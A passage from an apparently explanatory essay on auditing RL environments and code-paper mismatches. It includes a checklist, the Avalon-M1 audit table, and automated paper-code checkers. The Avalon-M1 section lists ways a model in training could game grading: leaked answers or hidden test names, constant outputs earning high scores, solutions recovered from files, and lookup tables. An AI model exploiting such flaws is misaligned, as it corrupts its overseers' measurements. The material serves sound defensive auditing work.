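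Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single agent's verdict is weak evidence for or against a paper's results. Repeating experiments at full scale is also a problem. Hugging Face offered $20 of GPU credit to each of the first 750 applicants, but one of the original 40-hour maze runs would cost $80 at $2 an hour.

### An audit checklist for a toy environment

A code audit looks for errors in existing code without reimplementing it. Auditors read the code and also run it on inputs with known answers, because many faults are easier to see that way.

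| Part of the code | Mistake to look for | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The wrong event earns reward | Script a walk onto the goal, past it and onto a hazard, and check the reward after every step |
| Termination | A timeout counts as a real ending | Let an idle agent run out of time, and check that the critic's target still includes the value of the next state |
| Reset | Something carries over between episodes | Pick up a key, reset with a fixed seed, and compare every variable with those of a new environment |
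| Level generator | The goal rarely moves, or nothing can reach it | Generate 10,000 levels, count the goal positions and run a path-finding program on each level |
| Observation wrappers | Pictures reach the network late, altered or in the wrong order | Send in numbered frames and read the numbers at the network's input |
| Seeding | The seed controls too little, or has no effect | Generate levels twice with one seed and once with another; only the first two sets should match. Include seed 0 |
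| Evaluation | The program mislabels what the agent did | Run one script that goes to the corner, one that goes to the object and one that stands still, and check all three labels |

Some of these tests take minutes. Generating 30 levels would expose the `randrange(1)` error, since a correct generator would put the flag in the same corner in all 30 only about once in 500 million attempts.

Observation wrappers, the code that changes the picture before it reaches the network, deserve particular care because competent programmers disagree about how to write them. Many agents receive the last few frames together to detect movement, but at the start of an episode there are no earlier frames. Hundal and colleagues found that Stable Baselines3 fills the gap with copies of the first frame, while another library, Dopamine, fills it with zeros. Neither is a bug, but a toy experiment with very short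 episodes could be sensitive to the choice because the filler would make up much of what the agent receives.

The evaluation test matters most for claims about goals. If the program labels a scripted agent that stands still as "went to the corner", it will count stuck agents as misaligned.

### The Avalon-M1 audit

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a much bigger audit. Avalon-M1 is a language model unrelated to the 2022 environment called Avalon. Its developers trained it to work in teams across 147 environments and, during training, merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. The table shows how many repositories had each kind of problem, and many had more than one.

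| Problem | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Answers, marking schemes or hidden test names leak to the model | 60 |
| Crashes and resource limits end sessions | 49 |
| The environment grades repeat submissions | 48 |
| Wrong grades or impossible tasks | 34 |
| An ungraded input ends the episode | 24 |
| Agents working at the same time interfere with each other | 24 |
| Checks block honest work, or results stay hidden | 23 |
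| A constant answer earns much of the score | 16 |
| Work meant to be from scratch relies on an existing tool | 15 |
| The model can recover the solution from files, code history or the internet | 14 |
| The reward favours the wrong behavior | 11 |
| An AI grader fails | 11 |
| Faulty task lists | 3 |
| The model's program stores answers in a lookup table | 2 |

The figure for repeat submissions counts environments that adopted a shared fix, so the fault itself may have affected fewer.

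Zarov and colleagues examined between 10,000 and 100,000 training sessions every one to three days, looking for error messages, suspicious commands and large groups of sessions with exactly the same score. In one environment, the model had to write a program that runs WebAssembly code. A program that printed "error" every time earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions received exactly that score. They then rebuilt what the highest-scoring sessions had submitted and checked what it did. These checks exposed many kinds of fault before anyone found them by reading code.

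The largest category of flaws has no close counterpart in toy environments, because a maze agent can't read hidden test names. Wrong grades, impossible tasks and episodes that end too soon do have counterparts, and so do constant answers, such as the script that only ran to the right in CoinRun. Zarov and colleagues recommend scoring trivial policies in advance and adjusting the reward until they earn about zero. An alignment researcher could instead leave the reward unchanged and report the trivial policies' scores beside the agent's.

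A false zero does more harm in training than a lost session, which can be dropped, because the agent learns from the false zero as if it had really failed. If the error happens more often after certain actions, training will teach the agent to avoid those actions. In a maze, this could create a preference that looks like a learned goal.

Fixes can introduce errors too. Some of the new checks blocked honest work, which is why 23 repositories appear in that row.

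### Automated checks of papers against code

Language models can compare a paper with its code and list mismatches, but the best models that Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested found only 46.7% of the real mismatches in their collection. The models had most trouble with undocumented choices, where the code contained something important that the paper left out.

In a hand check of the models' reports on 20 papers, 9 of GPT-5's 75 reports (12%) were false alarms. The rate was 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% for GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller open model.

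*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by checking in both directions. Some of its AI agents start from a paper and look for each step in the code, while others start from the code and look for each important step in the paper. A further round of discussion removes reported mismatches that depend on reading too much into a vague sentence. With GPT-5.4, the system found 80.4% of the mismatches in the same collection, compared with 58.7% for a single agent using the same model.

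On 20 recent papers, the system made 45 valid reports and 3 invalid ones, so 6% of its reports were false alarms. A simpler team of agents made 46 valid reports and 21 invalid ones, or 31% false alarms. Because these percentages are shares of reports, they don't measure how often the system would raise an alarm about a paper with no mismatches.

A check with so few false alarms is worth running on any toy environment before publication. A clean report is weaker evidence than a reported mismatch, though. The collection leaves out ordinary bugs, so we can infer little from the 80.4% about how many coding errors the system would catch, and a checker can't find a mismatch if the paper and the code share the same mistake.

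### Why a bug doesn't settle the question

An error in the code may have no effect on the conclusion. One of Knight and Leveson's programmers typed `y[i]` where the program needed `y[j]`, which gave a point the wrong coordinates, but the program failed on only 1,297 of a million tests. Hundal and colleagues tested three code differences in PPO libraries, and two of them didn't account for the gaps in scores.

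Tests that use random actions can also make a bug seem less important than it is. If triggering a rare bug increases reward, training will push a reinforcement learning agent toward it. The faulty line's effect is therefore better measured by how often it affects the trained agent's episodes than by how often it affects random ones.

If a bug affects only the evaluation, the researcher can fix the code and rescore the saved episodes without retraining. If it affects training, she has to train new agents with and without the fix, using several seeds for each, and compare the results.

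The result could still support the original claim. Suppose the builder of the flag grid corrects her code to `randrange(2)`, trains ten new agents, and finds that they still go to the top right corner wherever the flag is. Her claim that agents ignore a moving flag would then have good support for the first time, because the flag never moved in her original experiment.
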